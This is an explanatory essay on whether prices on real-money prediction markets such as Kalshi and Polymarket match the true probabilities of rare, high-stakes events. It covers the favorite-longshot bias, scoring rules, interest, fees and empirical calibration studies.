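# How Well Calibrated Are Real-Money Markets on Rare, High-Stakes Events?

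## Event contracts, prices and calibration

An event contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. People trade these contracts on event markets, which most newspapers call prediction markets. The two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, list contracts on football games, interest rates, wars, bank failures and progress in artificial intelligence. Journalists and investors commonly read the prices as probabilities, so they take a price of 5 cents to mean a 5 percent chance. Whether this is accurate for unlikely events with grave consequences is a narrower question than whether the markets forecast well in general. The answer depends on how prices form and on how anyone can check very small probabilities against actual outcomes.

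A trader can buy either side of an event contract. In a contract on whether a certain bank will fail by the end of the year, for example, a YES share might cost 5 cents and a NO share 95 cents. If the bank fails, the YES holder receives a dollar and gains 95 cents, while the NO holder loses 95 cents. If the bank survives, the NO holder receives the dollar and gains 5 cents, a return of about 5.3 percent, while the YES holder loses 5 cents. The two stakes add up to the dollar that the winner collects. Winners are paid after settlement, the exchange's decision on whether the event happened, but holders can sell their shares before then. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) gives the real example of a Polymarket YES share on Donald Trump winning the 2024 presidential election. Someone who bought it at 8 cents and held it to settlement made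 92 cents, a return of 1,150 percent.

The price at which a buyer would break even on average reflects the event's probability. If a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing, a YES share pays 5 cents on average, so a buyer at 5 cents breaks even over many such bets. A trader who puts the chance at 8 percent expects to make 3 cents a share and buys YES. Another who puts it at 2 percent values the NO share at 98 cents and buys it for 95. Such purchases move the price up or down until neither side finds a bargain. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) summarizes a long line of economic work which holds that this trading combines traders' private information into one forecast. This conclusion depends on traders caring only about average gains and valuing a dollar as much after the event as without it. Both assumptions are weaker when the event is a disaster.

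### Order books and exchanges

A contract's price is less definite than the bank example suggests. Traders post offers that state a side, a price and a quantity, and the exchange lists the waiting offers in an order book. The trader whose offer is waiting is the maker, and the trader who accepts it is the taker. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, describe a Kalshi contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3 percent in April 2025. Six days before the official figure came out, a taker could buy YES at 32 cents or NO at 72 cents. These add up to $1.04 because the NO offer came from a maker bidding only 28 cents for YES. The gap between 28 and 32 is the bid–ask spread. A trader who thought 32 cents was too much could bid 30 and become a maker, at the risk that nobody would accept. Only $33.60 worth of YES was available at 32 cents, and a taker who wanted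 more had to pay 33.

Kalshi's website showed the last traded price, 28 cents, as a probability of 28 percent, although the bids and offers were consistent with anything from 28 to 32 percent. A four-cent spread hardly matters in that range, but on a longshot (a contract with a low price), bids at 3 cents and offers at 7 leave the implied probability uncertain by a factor of more than two. The contracts that Bürgi and colleagues studied traded only in whole cents, from 1 to 99, so nobody could buy at a price that matched a chance of one in a thousand.

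The Iowa Electronic Markets began as a real-money market that the University of Iowa ran on its computer network for the 1988 US presidential election. Its prices forecast the candidates' vote shares better than opinion polls did. Both the Iowa markets and PredictIt, a later political market, capped how much each trader could stake. Kalshi received a license from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, in November 2020 and opened the next year without stake limits. Polymarket's traders have paid in USD Coin, a cryptocurrency token meant to keep a value of one dollar. Researchers can follow each account through Polymarket's public trading records.

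Both exchanges have grown very fast. Their combined monthly volume rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, according to the Pew Research Center analysis *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026). Kalshi's volume alone rose from $40 billion in August to nearly $100 billion in October, according to a Chinese report on the company's fundraising, *IPO前再融一轮！传Kalshi再启私募融资，估值冲至650亿美元* (金融界, 2026).

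These totals overstate the money at risk, because Kalshi counts each contract at its face value of one dollar, whatever the buyer paid. The distortion is largest for parlays, which pay only if several outcomes all occur. Gouker (2026) reports in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* that parlays made up about $68 billion of Kalshi's roughly $142 billion of volume in the third quarter of 2026. Tupikova (2026) found in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* that longshot parlays accounted for 38 percent of the $3 billion traded on a record Saturday in September, on stakes of $4.1 million, or about a third of a cent per dollar of face value. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted the dollars that buyers paid on Polymarket, which totaled $24.6 billion over 588 million trades between November 2022 and March 2026.

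Little of this money is traded on high-stakes events. Sports and combination contracts made up about 85 percent of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, 2026, and finance and economics together made up less than 1 percent (Chernikova 2026, *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*). Elections draw more trading, with $8.5 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket for the 2024 elections and $2.7 billion for the 2026 midterms (Radde 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*). According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026), 2,821 contracts on risks such as military strikes, epidemics and bank failures had a total volume of $3.8 billion and a median volume of $82,000.

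### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated market, events priced at 5 cents happen about 5 percent of the time. A single outcome can almost never show that a price was wrong. In December 2021, Kalshi listed a contract on whether Germany would record more than 35,000 COVID cases in a given week. It traded at 3 percent a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it settled YES. Asterisk counts this as a big miss, and perhaps it was, but a perfectly calibrated market would produce about three such surprises in every hundred contracts at that price, so calibration has to be judged across many contracts.

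Researchers judge calibration with a chart. They sort settled contracts into bins by price and plot the share of each bin that won against the price. If prices match frequencies, the points fall on a 45-degree line. A point below the line means those contracts won less often than their price implied. Bürgi and colleagues built such a chart from 313,972 Kalshi prices, taken from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025, with a separate bin for every cent. The points follow the line closely enough that the three economists call the prices "pretty good predictors of outcomes", though the points for low-priced contracts fall below the line.

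The choices behind a chart like this matter most for small probabilities. Wider bins hold more contracts and give steadier win rates, but a bin running from 1 to 10 cents combines events whose chances may differ tenfold. The results also depend on when the price is measured. Bürgi and colleagues used the last trade before closing and, where they could, the price at 24-hour intervals back to ten days earlier, while Asterisk used the midpoint between bids and offers 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. Two studies of the same exchange can therefore report different calibration even if neither made a mistake.

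Sample size is the harder limit. With 100 independent contracts at 5 cents, a calibrated market should produce about five wins, but luck alone will often produce anywhere from one to nine. With 1,000 contracts, the plausible range for the win rate narrows to between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. But contracts are often not independent. For example, one inflation figure settles both "above 0.3 percent" and "above 0.4 percent." The 46,282 contracts in the Kalshi data came from only 12,403 events, and the economists widened their margins of error to account for this dependence.

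### Scoring rules and the tail

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If five of 100 events will happen, a forecaster who gives each event a 5 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster who gives ten of the events a 50 percent chance and the other ninety zero is also perfectly calibrated if all five fall among the ten. The second forecast is far more informative because it correctly rules out ninety events.

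The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.0475 and the second 0.025. For events whose true frequency is p, a forecast of f earns on average

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term of the expected Brier score is due to chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is the penalty for being wrong. Because it squares the error, the Brier score is a poor measure for rare events. If a forecast is 3 percent for events that happen 1 percent of the time, the penalty is 0.02 squared, or 0.0004, on top of an unavoidable 0.0099. But the forecast is three times too high, and someone who bought at 3 cents would lose two thirds of the stake on average. The penalty is the same for a forecast of 52 percent on events that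 happen half the time, but someone who bought at 52 cents would lose only about 4 percent on average.

The logarithmic score behaves differently. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened, so an event that occurs after a 3 percent forecast costs 3.5 points and one that occurs after a 0.1 percent forecast costs 6.9. Again lower is better. The average penalties for three errors compare as follows:

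| Forecast | True frequency | Odds off by a factor of | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50% | 1.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| 3% | 1% | 3.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0092 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10.1 | 0.00008 | 0.0141 |

The last row is the most worrying for disasters, because a forecaster who understates a 1 percent danger tenfold gets a smaller Brier penalty than one who overstates it threefold. The logarithmic score penalizes the understatement more, but a single event after a forecast of zero makes its average infinite, and a handful of surprises can dominate a long record. Distinguishing the 3 percent forecaster from one who correctly said 1 percent, with a score difference two standard errors from zero, takes about 400 independent events under the Brier score and about 580 under the logarithmic score. Nobody has 400 independent events of one kind for elections or wars. The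 average Brier score over thousands of contracts can therefore be good even when the prices of the cheapest ones have large proportional errors.

### The favorite-longshot bias

The favorite-longshot bias is the pattern in which low-priced contracts (longshots) win less often than their prices imply and high-priced contracts (favorites) win more often.

Studies define longshots and favorites differently. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, for instance, treat purchases below 10 cents as longshots and purchases at 90 cents or more as favorites. Overpriced longshots and underpriced favorites are often opposite sides of the same trade, but their returns differ greatly. In an illustration from Bürgi and colleagues, a 5-cent contract that wins 3 percent of the time is overpriced by 2 cents, and its buyers lose 40 percent of their money on average. The NO share on that contract costs 95 cents, wins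 97 percent of the time and earns an average of 2.1 percent.

Economists have studied the bias in betting since a 1949 paper by Griffith, and they still disagree about its causes. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns against assuming any single explanation without evidence from the market in question. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* cites work that found the reverse bias in some betting on baseball and ice hockey, so a correction that suits one group of contracts could worsen calibration in another.

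### Rare and high-stakes events

"Rare" here means a probability below about 10 percent, and the difficulties grow as it falls toward 1 percent. "High-stakes" means that the event would seriously harm many people who hold no contract on it. Many contracts meet only the first condition, and about a third of the prices in the Kalshi data are 10 cents or less. Large archives of contracts on events such as an outsider winning a tennis match provide a good deal of evidence about low prices in general. Contracts on wars and financial collapses are far fewer, and traders may behave differently when the event would also hurt them.

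Small errors in small probabilities can reverse decisions about rare, high-stakes events. Suppose a government could spend $800 million to prevent a loss of $40 billion. The expected loss is $400 million at a 1 percent chance, which makes the spending look wasteful, but $1.2 billion at 3 percent, which makes it look worthwhile. A market price of 3 cents when the true probability was 1 percent would barely worsen the market's Brier score, but it would wrongly favor the spending.

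Artificial intelligence raises the problem in two forms. The first is a capability jump, in which an AI system does something no AI system could do before, much sooner than most forecasters expected. The exchange would very likely still be open the day after a jump, and holders of winning contracts would collect dollars worth about as much as the day before. The obstacles are thin trading and loosely defined questions. Asterisk found only a few dozen AI contracts, with $25 million of volume, on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date.

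An AI catastrophe is a disaster caused by AI systems on the scale of a collapse of society or worse. Someone who buys YES on one at 5 cents profits only if the exchange survives to settle the contract and the buyer survives to spend the dollar. Even a trader who was certain that the catastrophe was coming could therefore have no reason to buy.

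## Why a fair price can differ from the true probability

Catastrophes are an extreme case, but the price of an ordinary contract can also differ from the true probability, even when every trader reasons well. This happens because traders disagree, have limited budgets, pay fees and could earn interest elsewhere. For a contract near 5 cents, some of these effects can be as large as the price itself.

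### Traders who disagree

A contract can trade at 5 cents even when traders' average estimate of the event's probability is not close to 5 percent, as Manski (2005) showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*. In Manski's model, many small traders hold different opinions, and each has a fixed budget unrelated to their opinion. Because they care only about average gains, they spend their whole budget on YES if they think the event is even slightly likelier than the price implies, and on NO if they think it is less likely.

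The YES and NO stakes add up to a dollar, so at a price of m dollars, YES buyers have put in a fraction m of all the money. Since budgets do not depend on opinions, YES buyers are also a fraction m of all traders. At 5 cents, 5 percent of traders think the event is more than 5 percent likely and 95 percent think it is less likely than that, but we can't infer anything more about their beliefs from the price.

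In Manski's model, traders' average opinion can lie between 0.25 and 9.75 percent when the price is 5 cents. It is lowest if 95 percent of traders consider the event impossible and the other 5 percent put it barely above 5 percent, and highest if the 95 percent put it just below 5 percent and the rest are certain it will happen. At a price of m, the average lies between m² and 2m − m². Manski pointed out that this interval is narrow in percentage points when the price is near zero or one, and considered such prices very informative. In proportion, however, low prices are the least informative. The upper bound is three times the lower one at 50 cents, 39 times at 5 cents and 199 times at 1 cent.

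Both extremes require strange patterns of opinion, but a simple pattern also produces a large gap. Suppose opinions range evenly from 0 to 10 percent, so that they average 5 percent. Manski's condition gives a price of 9.1 cents, because 9.1 percent of these traders think the event is more than 9.1 percent likely. Optimists have this much influence because, at a price of 5 cents, a dollar buys 20 YES shares but only about one NO share. A few optimists can therefore buy all the YES shares that a much larger group of doubters wants to sell.

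Traders who learn from the price may still make the same bets. If a trader thinks the chance is 8 percent, sees a price of 5 cents and moves halfway toward it, the new estimate is 6.5 percent. That is still above the price, so the trader still spends the whole budget on YES.

The weak point is the assumption that people bet everything they have on a slight advantage. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replaced it with traders who dislike risk. In their basic model, a trader values money logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of wealth is equally welcome. With wealth y and an opinion q, this trader buys

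y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

shares at a price of p, where a negative number means buying NO. At 5 cents, someone with $1,000 who puts the chance at 8 percent buys 632 YES shares for about $32, whereas Manski's trader would buy 20,000 for the full $1,000. Someone with $1,000 who puts the chance at 2 percent buys 632 NO shares for $600. The two orders match, and the price stays at 5 cents, halfway between the two opinions. Because the size of each order is proportional to the gap between opinion and price, buying and selling always balance at the average opinion. If richer traders think differently from poorer ones, the average is weighted by wealth.

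The price matches the average belief less exactly when traders have other attitudes to risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated traders whose probability estimates spanned 10 percentage points and found that the price usually stayed within a point of the average estimate. Traders less risk-averse than those with logarithmic utility pushed prices toward 50 cents, and more risk-averse traders pushed them toward the extremes. The gaps were largest near zero and one, and near zero a single point can be most of the price.

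Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared prices with recorded opinions. In a free contest called Probability Football, about 1,320 players a game stated each team's chance of winning, and real-money prices stayed close to their average answer. Where the two differed, the prices were slightly more extreme, which is the opposite of what Manski's model implies. The economists also looked at the eve of the 2004 presidential election, when a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents and about 62 percent of people in polls expected him to win. From those two figures, they estimated that people on average gave Bush a 54 to 59 percent chance, depending on the preferences and patterns of opinion assumed.

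Wolfers and Zitzewitz argue that Manski's model is a worst case, and this evidence supports them, but it comes mostly from prices in the middle of the range. They warn that prices near zero or one may be less reliable when opinions differ widely, when trading is restricted or when traders are unusually willing to take risks. Contracts on unlikely disasters often meet at least the first of these conditions.

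Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objected instead that the claim had been that prices predict well, not that they equal the average belief, and that Manski had not shown that anything predicts better. This is fair, but a second theoretical result bears directly on prediction. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects*, studied traders who start with different opinions, then all see the same news and interpret it in the same way. Suppose the news favors one team in a soccer match. The price of a bet on that team rises, so its supporters can afford fewer shares, while the other side can afford more of theirs. The market balances only if some doubters switch to the favored team, and the price must stay low enough to attract them, so it rises too little. In the same way, bad news about a longshot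 leaves its price too high.

The gap between the price and the probability can be large. In one example, opinions before the news range evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and a neutral observer starts at 50 percent. After the news, the observer's odds are the square of the odds in the price. A price of 5 cents means odds of 1 to 19, so the observer's odds are 1 to 361, or a probability of 0.28 percent.

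Without budget limits, the distortion is smaller but does not disappear. If the same traders value money logarithmically, the price equals their average opinion, yet a 5-cent price still corresponds to an observer's probability of about 1.5 percent. The average is higher because a trader who began 99 percent sure would still put the chance at 60 percent after the same news. When a group includes such traders, its average opinion is a poor estimate of the probability, even if the price matches it exactly.

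An even spread of opinion from 0 to 100 percent is extreme, and with less disagreement the price is closer to the observer's probability. Ottaviani and Sørensen's model therefore predicts a larger favorite-longshot bias where opinions differ more, as Page and Clemen found for political contracts. Researchers can measure this bias by fitting a straight line that predicts the logarithm of the odds at which events happened from the logarithm of the odds in the prices. The line's slope is called the recalibration slope. A slope of 1 means the prices need no stretching, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50 cents. In the example with budget limits, the slope is 2.

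### Money tied up until settlement

Someone who thinks a 4-cent longshot has no chance can buy NO at 96 cents and expect to collect a dollar at settlement. If settlement is a year away, the return is about 4.2 percent, so the trade is hardly worth making if a safe account pays 4 percent.

Let q be the true probability, p the price of YES, r the safe yearly return and T the years to settlement. A NO share costs 1 − p and pays 1 − q on average, while the same money in the safe account would grow to (1 − p)(1 + r)^T. Buying NO beats the account only when p is above

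1 − (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T

A price can therefore be as high as this limit without giving anyone a reason to sell. With q = 0, r = 4 percent and T = 1, the limit is 3.8 cents for an event that cannot happen. If the event has a 1 percent chance, the limit is 4.8 cents with the same r and T.

YES buyers need a return too, but they tie up far less money. For a 1 percent event a year away, buying YES beats the safe account only at prices below 0.96 cents. Between 0.96 and 4.8 cents, neither buying YES nor buying NO beats the account. This range is 3.8 cents wide whatever the probability, but for a longshot nearly all of it lies above the true probability.

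Interest on open positions lowers the limit. Kalshi pays interest on cash and on open positions, including the money that backs them. The rate is now 3.50 percent a year, down from 4.05 percent at launch, and can change at any time. Only US users with an average monthly balance of at least $250 qualify. A qualifying trader who could earn 4 percent elsewhere gives up only half a percentage point, so the one-year limit for an impossible event falls from 3.8 cents to about 0.5 cents.

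However, a safe account may not be the right comparison. Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, a blog post that welcomed Kalshi's decision, put the average return on a diversified set of stocks at about 7 percent a year. Stocks are risky, but anyone willing to hold them gives up a higher average return by tying money up in a NO share. The table gives the highest price, in cents, at which an impossible event can trade before selling it becomes worthwhile.

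| Time to settlement | Alternative pays 4%, no interest | Alternative pays 4%, exchange pays 3.5% | Alternative pays 7%, no interest | Alternative pays 7%, exchange pays 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 year | 3.8 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| 4 years | 14.5 | 2.2 | 23.7 | 14.0 |

Polymarket has a narrower scheme, which pays a "holding reward" of 4.00 percent a year from its own treasury on only 13 listed political questions, such as the 2028 presidential election, a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine and whether Vladimir Putin will leave office before 2027. The reward removes the whole limit for a trader whose alternative is a 4 percent account. The no-interest columns apply to every other Polymarket contract, including those on epidemics or bank failures. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage that offers contracts from several exchanges, advertises 3.13 percent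 on contracts from one of them, ForecastEx.

Traders can also tie up less money when they hold NO positions on several outcomes, at most one of which can happen. At most one of those positions can lose, so Kalshi does not hold their full cost. In its example, two NO positions cost $1.30 together, but at least one must pay a dollar, so Kalshi takes only 30 cents from the account. This helps someone selling longshots in a field of twenty candidates, but not someone selling a single contract on a bank collapse. Borrowing would help that seller, but when Kalshi's affiliate won a license for margin trading in March 2026, the exchange still needed regulators to approve trades without full collateral, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Secures License to Offer Margin Trading to Pros* (2026).

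The price can be below the limit because a NO buyer can sell before settlement if the price of YES falls, which shortens the time the money is tied up, and because some traders have no better use for their cash. Even so, a price of 3 cents on an event a year or more away is compatible with a probability of zero unless the exchange pays interest.

### The value of money after the event

The discussion so far assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a trader whether or not the event happens. That is reasonable for a tennis match but not for a banking collapse, in which a trader might lose their job and most of their pension just as the contract pays out.

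Let a dollar received after the event be worth k times a dollar received without it. Someone who buys YES at price p gains 1 − p with probability q, and each of those dollars counts k times. With probability 1 − q the buyer loses p. The two sides balance when kq(1 − p) = (1 − q)p, so the break-even price is

p = kq / (1 − q + kq)

This is a simple form of a condition that Ottaviani and Sørensen use for risk-averse traders. The odds implied by the price equal the trader's own odds, multiplied by the value of an extra dollar if the event happens and divided by its value if it does not.

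The break-even price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens depends on k, the value of that promised dollar to the buyer relative to a dollar if the event doesn't happen. For an event with a 2 percent chance, the break-even price is 5.8 cents if k is 3. A person who values money logarithmically has a k of 3 if the event would destroy two thirds of their wealth, so paying up to 5.8 cents is sensible insurance. If k is 0.1, because prices have soared or the exchange will probably not pay, the break-even price is 0.2 cents. If k is 0, the contract is worth nothing at any probability, which is the problem with contracts on an AI catastrophe.

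Inferring a probability from a price requires solving the formula for the probability. A price of 5 cents implies a probability of 1.7 percent if k is 3 and 34 percent if k is 0.1. Disagreement about k can therefore matter more than careful measurement of the price.

The price depends on the k of the traders who set it. If an earthquake in one country raises k to 3 for its residents, foreigners with a k of 1 can profit by selling them contracts at 5.8 cents, and will push the price toward 2 cents as long as they have enough money. A high k keeps the price high only when the disaster also hurts most potential sellers, or when the unaffected sellers lack the money to take the other side. Similarly, if some traders have a low k, well-funded buyers who expect the dollar to keep its value would bid the price back up. The distortion should therefore be largest for worldwide disasters.

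Wolfers and Zitzewitz rule this effect out by assuming that the event changes a trader's wealth only through the contract, which amounts to setting k to 1. Archives of settled sports contracts provide no test of that assumption, because a match rarely changes a trader's wealth in any other way.

### Why people overpay for longshots

The favorite-longshot bias is much older than today's exchanges, and economists have tested its causes mostly at racetracks. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) uses records of all 6.4 million starts in US horse races from 1992 to 2001. Random bets lost 23 percent on average, bets on the favorite in every race lost 5.5 percent, and bets on horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61 percent.

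Bettors might lose so much on longshots because they love risk and accept a worse average return for the chance of a large win, or because they treat tiny chances as if they were larger. Data on win bets can't distinguish these theories, because any pattern of returns can be explained equally well by either a curve for how bettors value money or a curve for how they distort probabilities.

Snowberg and Wolfers used exacta bets to test whether bettors misjudge probabilities or love risk. An exacta pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. Suppose one horse is at 4 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of 20 percent, and another is at 9 to 1, or 10 percent. If the first horse wins, the other's chance of coming second is its share of the remaining 80 percent, which is 12.5 percent. Bettors who misjudge each step and then multiply would price the exacta at 2.5 percent,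 or 39 to 1. They would price the reverse order at 2.2 percent, or 44 to 1. The average odds in the data matched both figures. Bettors who loved risk would have paid extra for exactas at such long odds, as they do for horses at long odds, and the exacta odds would have been shorter.

The theory of misjudged probabilities also did better across the whole sample. Its predictions were closer to the actual price in 58 percent of 197,551 exactas and in 71 percent of 137,756 trifectas, which require the first three horses in order. For quinellas, where the order of the first two does not matter, the figure was 54 percent. Neither theory explained the prices of pairs of long-odds horses well. The result depends on bettors judging a compound bet in steps. If they misjudged the final probability as a whole, the predictions would be the same as those for love of risk.

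Barberis's *The Psychology of Tail Events* distinguishes two reasons people may act as if a rare event were more likely than it is. They may overestimate its probability, taking 0.1 percent for 0.2 percent, or they may know the probability and still give it too much weight when they decide. For example, many people who know the odds prefer a 0.1 percent chance of $5,000 to a certain $5, and also prefer paying $5 to facing a 0.1 percent chance of losing $5,000. Better information would correct an overestimate, but it would not change what a well-informed person with these preferences is willing to pay.

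The bias may not run in the same direction for every kind of rare event. Barberis cites experiments by Hertwig and colleagues in which people gave rare outcomes too little weight when they learned the odds by drawing samples instead of reading a description, partly because some of them never drew the rare outcome. Before 2008 most people seem to have thought a severe financial crisis very unlikely, perhaps because they could not easily recall one that had begun in similar conditions. Markets may overprice a disaster that people have seen many times in films and underprice, or not list at all, one that nobody has thought about.

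Prices can differ from true probabilities even when no bettor misjudges the odds, because bettors have different information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010) modeled racetrack pools, in which winners share the money and nobody knows the final odds when betting. Suppose there are two horses, each bettor picks the winner two times in three, and one horse ends up with exactly one more bet than the other. The other bets cancel out, so the extra bet gives that horse a two-thirds chance of winning. With three bettors, the pool odds also imply two thirds, but with eleven the split is six to five and the odds imply only 55 percent. The pool understates the favorite's chance because bettors cannot see one another's choices in time to react. With one bettor, the odds imply 100 percent, which overstates it. The model predicts that the bias against favorites grows with more informed bettors and reverses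 where noise dominates, as in lotteries.

Traders on an order book can see the price and respond, which would remove this distortion, except perhaps in the last minutes before an event, when no one has time to react. Theories of the bias in fixed-odds betting fit exchanges better. Whelan showed that disagreement among gamblers, combined with risk-averse bookmakers, can produce the bias even when bookmakers compete. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan later built a model of makers and takers on Kalshi.

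All of these errors would attract sellers if selling cost nothing. If a NO buyer pays a fee of f per share, the limit from the previous formula rises by f. Sacra's *Polymarket's 0.3% Blended Take* puts fees at about 1.2 percent of volume on Kalshi and 0.3 percent on Polymarket, which began charging traders only in January 2026. Because of how Kalshi counts volume, its fee averages about 1.2 cents per one-dollar contract across all prices. A half-cent fee would take half the profit from someone selling a worthless longshot at 1 cent.

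The one-cent minimum price is another floor. Buyers who pay it for a one-in-a-thousand chance lose 90 percent of their money on average. Many people will not buy at that price, and a contract that nobody buys has no traded price for researchers to collect.

### Observations that would separate the causes

Several of these causes can affect the same contract, so a chart showing that longshots win less often than their prices imply is not enough to identify which are responsible. But the causes predict different patterns across time, subject and type of bet.

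| Cause | What researchers should see if it is important |
|---|---|
| Disagreement and limited budgets | Overpricing grows with the spread of traders' opinions and shrinks when sellers bring more money |
| Money tied up | Overpricing grows with time to settlement and falls when an exchange starts paying interest |
| Value of money after the event | Errors appear on events that change traders' wealth, and their direction depends on whether k is above or below 1 |
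| Overweighting or overestimating small probabilities | Overpricing persists in the last hours before settlement, and a parlay costs about as much as its parts multiplied together |
| Love of risk | Overpricing also persists, but a parlay costs more than its parts multiplied together |
| Differences in information | The bias is larger with many informed bettors and reverses with few, and it weakens where traders can react to the price |
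| Fees and the minimum price | Overpricing is a similar number of cents on all subjects and is smaller where fees are lower or prices can move in fractions of a cent |

A bias that shrinks in the final weeks could come from either disagreement or tied-up money, because traders also tend to agree more as an event approaches. Changes in the interest paid on positions are a cleaner test, because they change the cost of holding a position without changing anyone's opinion. Researchers could compare year-long Kalshi contracts before and after the exchange began paying interest, or follow a Polymarket contract before and after it joined the reward list. Comparing contracts on the list with those off it would be less reliable, since Polymarket chose which ones to include.

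Parlays offer a modern version of the exacta test, with two complications. The legs are often correlated, as when a team is more likely to win if its star player scores heavily, and market makers may charge a larger margin on parlays than on single contracts. A researcher would need to account for both before attributing a high price to love of risk.

The value of money after the event is the hardest cause to test, because a direct test needs many settled contracts on serious disasters. Researchers could instead compare disaster prices with forecasts from people who have no money at stake. Prices well above those forecasts would fit a k above 1, but they would also fit tied-up money or overweighting. To narrow the explanations, researchers could use contracts close to settlement, where interest hardly matters, and compare them with equally cheap contracts on harmless events, which should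 show similar overweighting.

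## How often cheap contracts pay off

Archives of settled contracts show that people who bought cheap contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket have mostly lost money. Estimates of the loss range from a few percent to more than 60 percent, though one way of averaging the Polymarket data produces a gain. The estimates differ partly because researchers use different methods to count contracts that belong to the same event.

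### Four years of trading on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues found that buyers of Kalshi contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60 percent of their money on average, after fees. Buyers of contracts above 50 cents made small gains. The study excluded contracts that had less than $1,000 of trading volume, had a final bid–ask spread above 20 cents, or were open for less than a day, such as hourly bets on stock indices.

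The economists also fitted a straight line that predicts the average profit on a YES contract from its price. If prices matched frequencies, the profit would be zero at every price. The fitted line, in cents and before fees, is

profit = −1.736 + 0.034 × price

A contract priced at 5 cents loses about 1.57 cents on average, so it wins about 3.4 percent of the time. The loss in cents is nearly the same for all cheap contracts, so it is a larger share of the price when the price is lower.

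| Price of YES | Win rate on the fitted line | Buyers' average loss before fees |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 8.6% | 14% |
| 5 cents | 3.4% | 31% |
| 2 cents | 0.3% | 83% |

The line can't be right at the lowest prices, because it gives a negative win rate at 1 cent. But it helps explain the loss of over 60 percent, which would be hard to reach without many contracts at 1 or 2 cents.

Becker (2026), in *The Microstructure of Wealth Transfer in Prediction Markets*, found a smaller error on the same exchange. Kalshi contracts priced at 5 cents won 4.18 percent of the time, so buyers lost about 16 percent before fees. The other win rate, 3.4 percent, is less than one percentage point lower but implies about twice the loss.

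More trading did not remove the error. Bürgi and colleagues divided contracts into five groups by volume and estimated the coefficient on price, which would be zero in an accurate market. It was largest, at 0.045, in the group with the least volume, and between 0.032 and 0.039 in the other four, with no steady improvement as volume rose. When they sorted contracts into five groups by average trade size instead, the coefficient was largest, at 0.043, in the group with the biggest trades.

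The bias may have weakened over time, as the same number fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in the first months of 2025. But the fitted lines for cheap YES contracts barely changed, with a 5-cent contract winning 3.4 percent of the time in 2024 and 3.3 percent in 2025. The improvement was in cheap NO contracts, which are bets against events the market considers very likely, whereas contracts on unlikely disasters are usually cheap on the YES side.

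Traders could have profited from the error by buying favorites. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6 percent on average, often within days, and could then have reinvested the money. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that professional investors stayed away because the markets were too small. Half of the contracts each had less than about $9,000 staked on them. Returns also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percent, and traders may not have known about the pattern before the study.

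### Makers, takers and misjudged probabilities

Averaged over all prices, makers lost 9.6 percent and takers lost 31.5 percent. These averages count a 5-cent purchase and the 95-cent purchase on the other side equally, so both groups can lose on average even though trading only moves money between them. Makers did better partly because they waited for better prices and partly because they paid no fee until April 2025. Takers paid a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract at a price of P dollars, which is 6.7 percent of the stake at 5 cents but 0.35 percent at 95 cents. Makers who bought cheap contracts also lost money, so fees and impatience can't explain the whole error.

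The economists built a model to find out how badly traders must misjudge probabilities to explain the losses. Each trader has a private estimate of the event's probability and buys one standard-size contract, either by accepting an existing offer (as a taker) or by posting a bid (as a maker). Suppose YES costs 10 cents plus a fee of 0.63 cents, and a trader could instead bid 8 cents with a 60 percent chance of a match. A trader who puts the probability at 12 percent expects to gain 1.37 cents by accepting and 2.4 cents by bidding, and so bids. At an estimate of 20 percent, the expected gains are 9.37 cents and 7.2 cents, so the trader accepts. Takers are therefore the people with the most extreme estimates, and on average they overpay.

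Disagreement alone does not reproduce the Kalshi results. If traders' estimates are right on average, makers in the model profit at every price, and they profit most on cheap contracts. Real makers lost money there. The economists therefore let the average estimate lean toward 50 percent:

average estimate = q + β(0.5 − q)

Here q is the true probability and β is the strength of the misjudgment. They compared the model's returns with the actual returns of makers and takers in ten price bands. The best-fitting versions all had β between 0.06 and 0.12, but several combinations of trader disagreement and the chance of a match fitted about equally well. Their preferred version sets β at 0.09, the chance of a match at 60 percent, and the standard deviation of traders' estimates at 10.7 percentage points.

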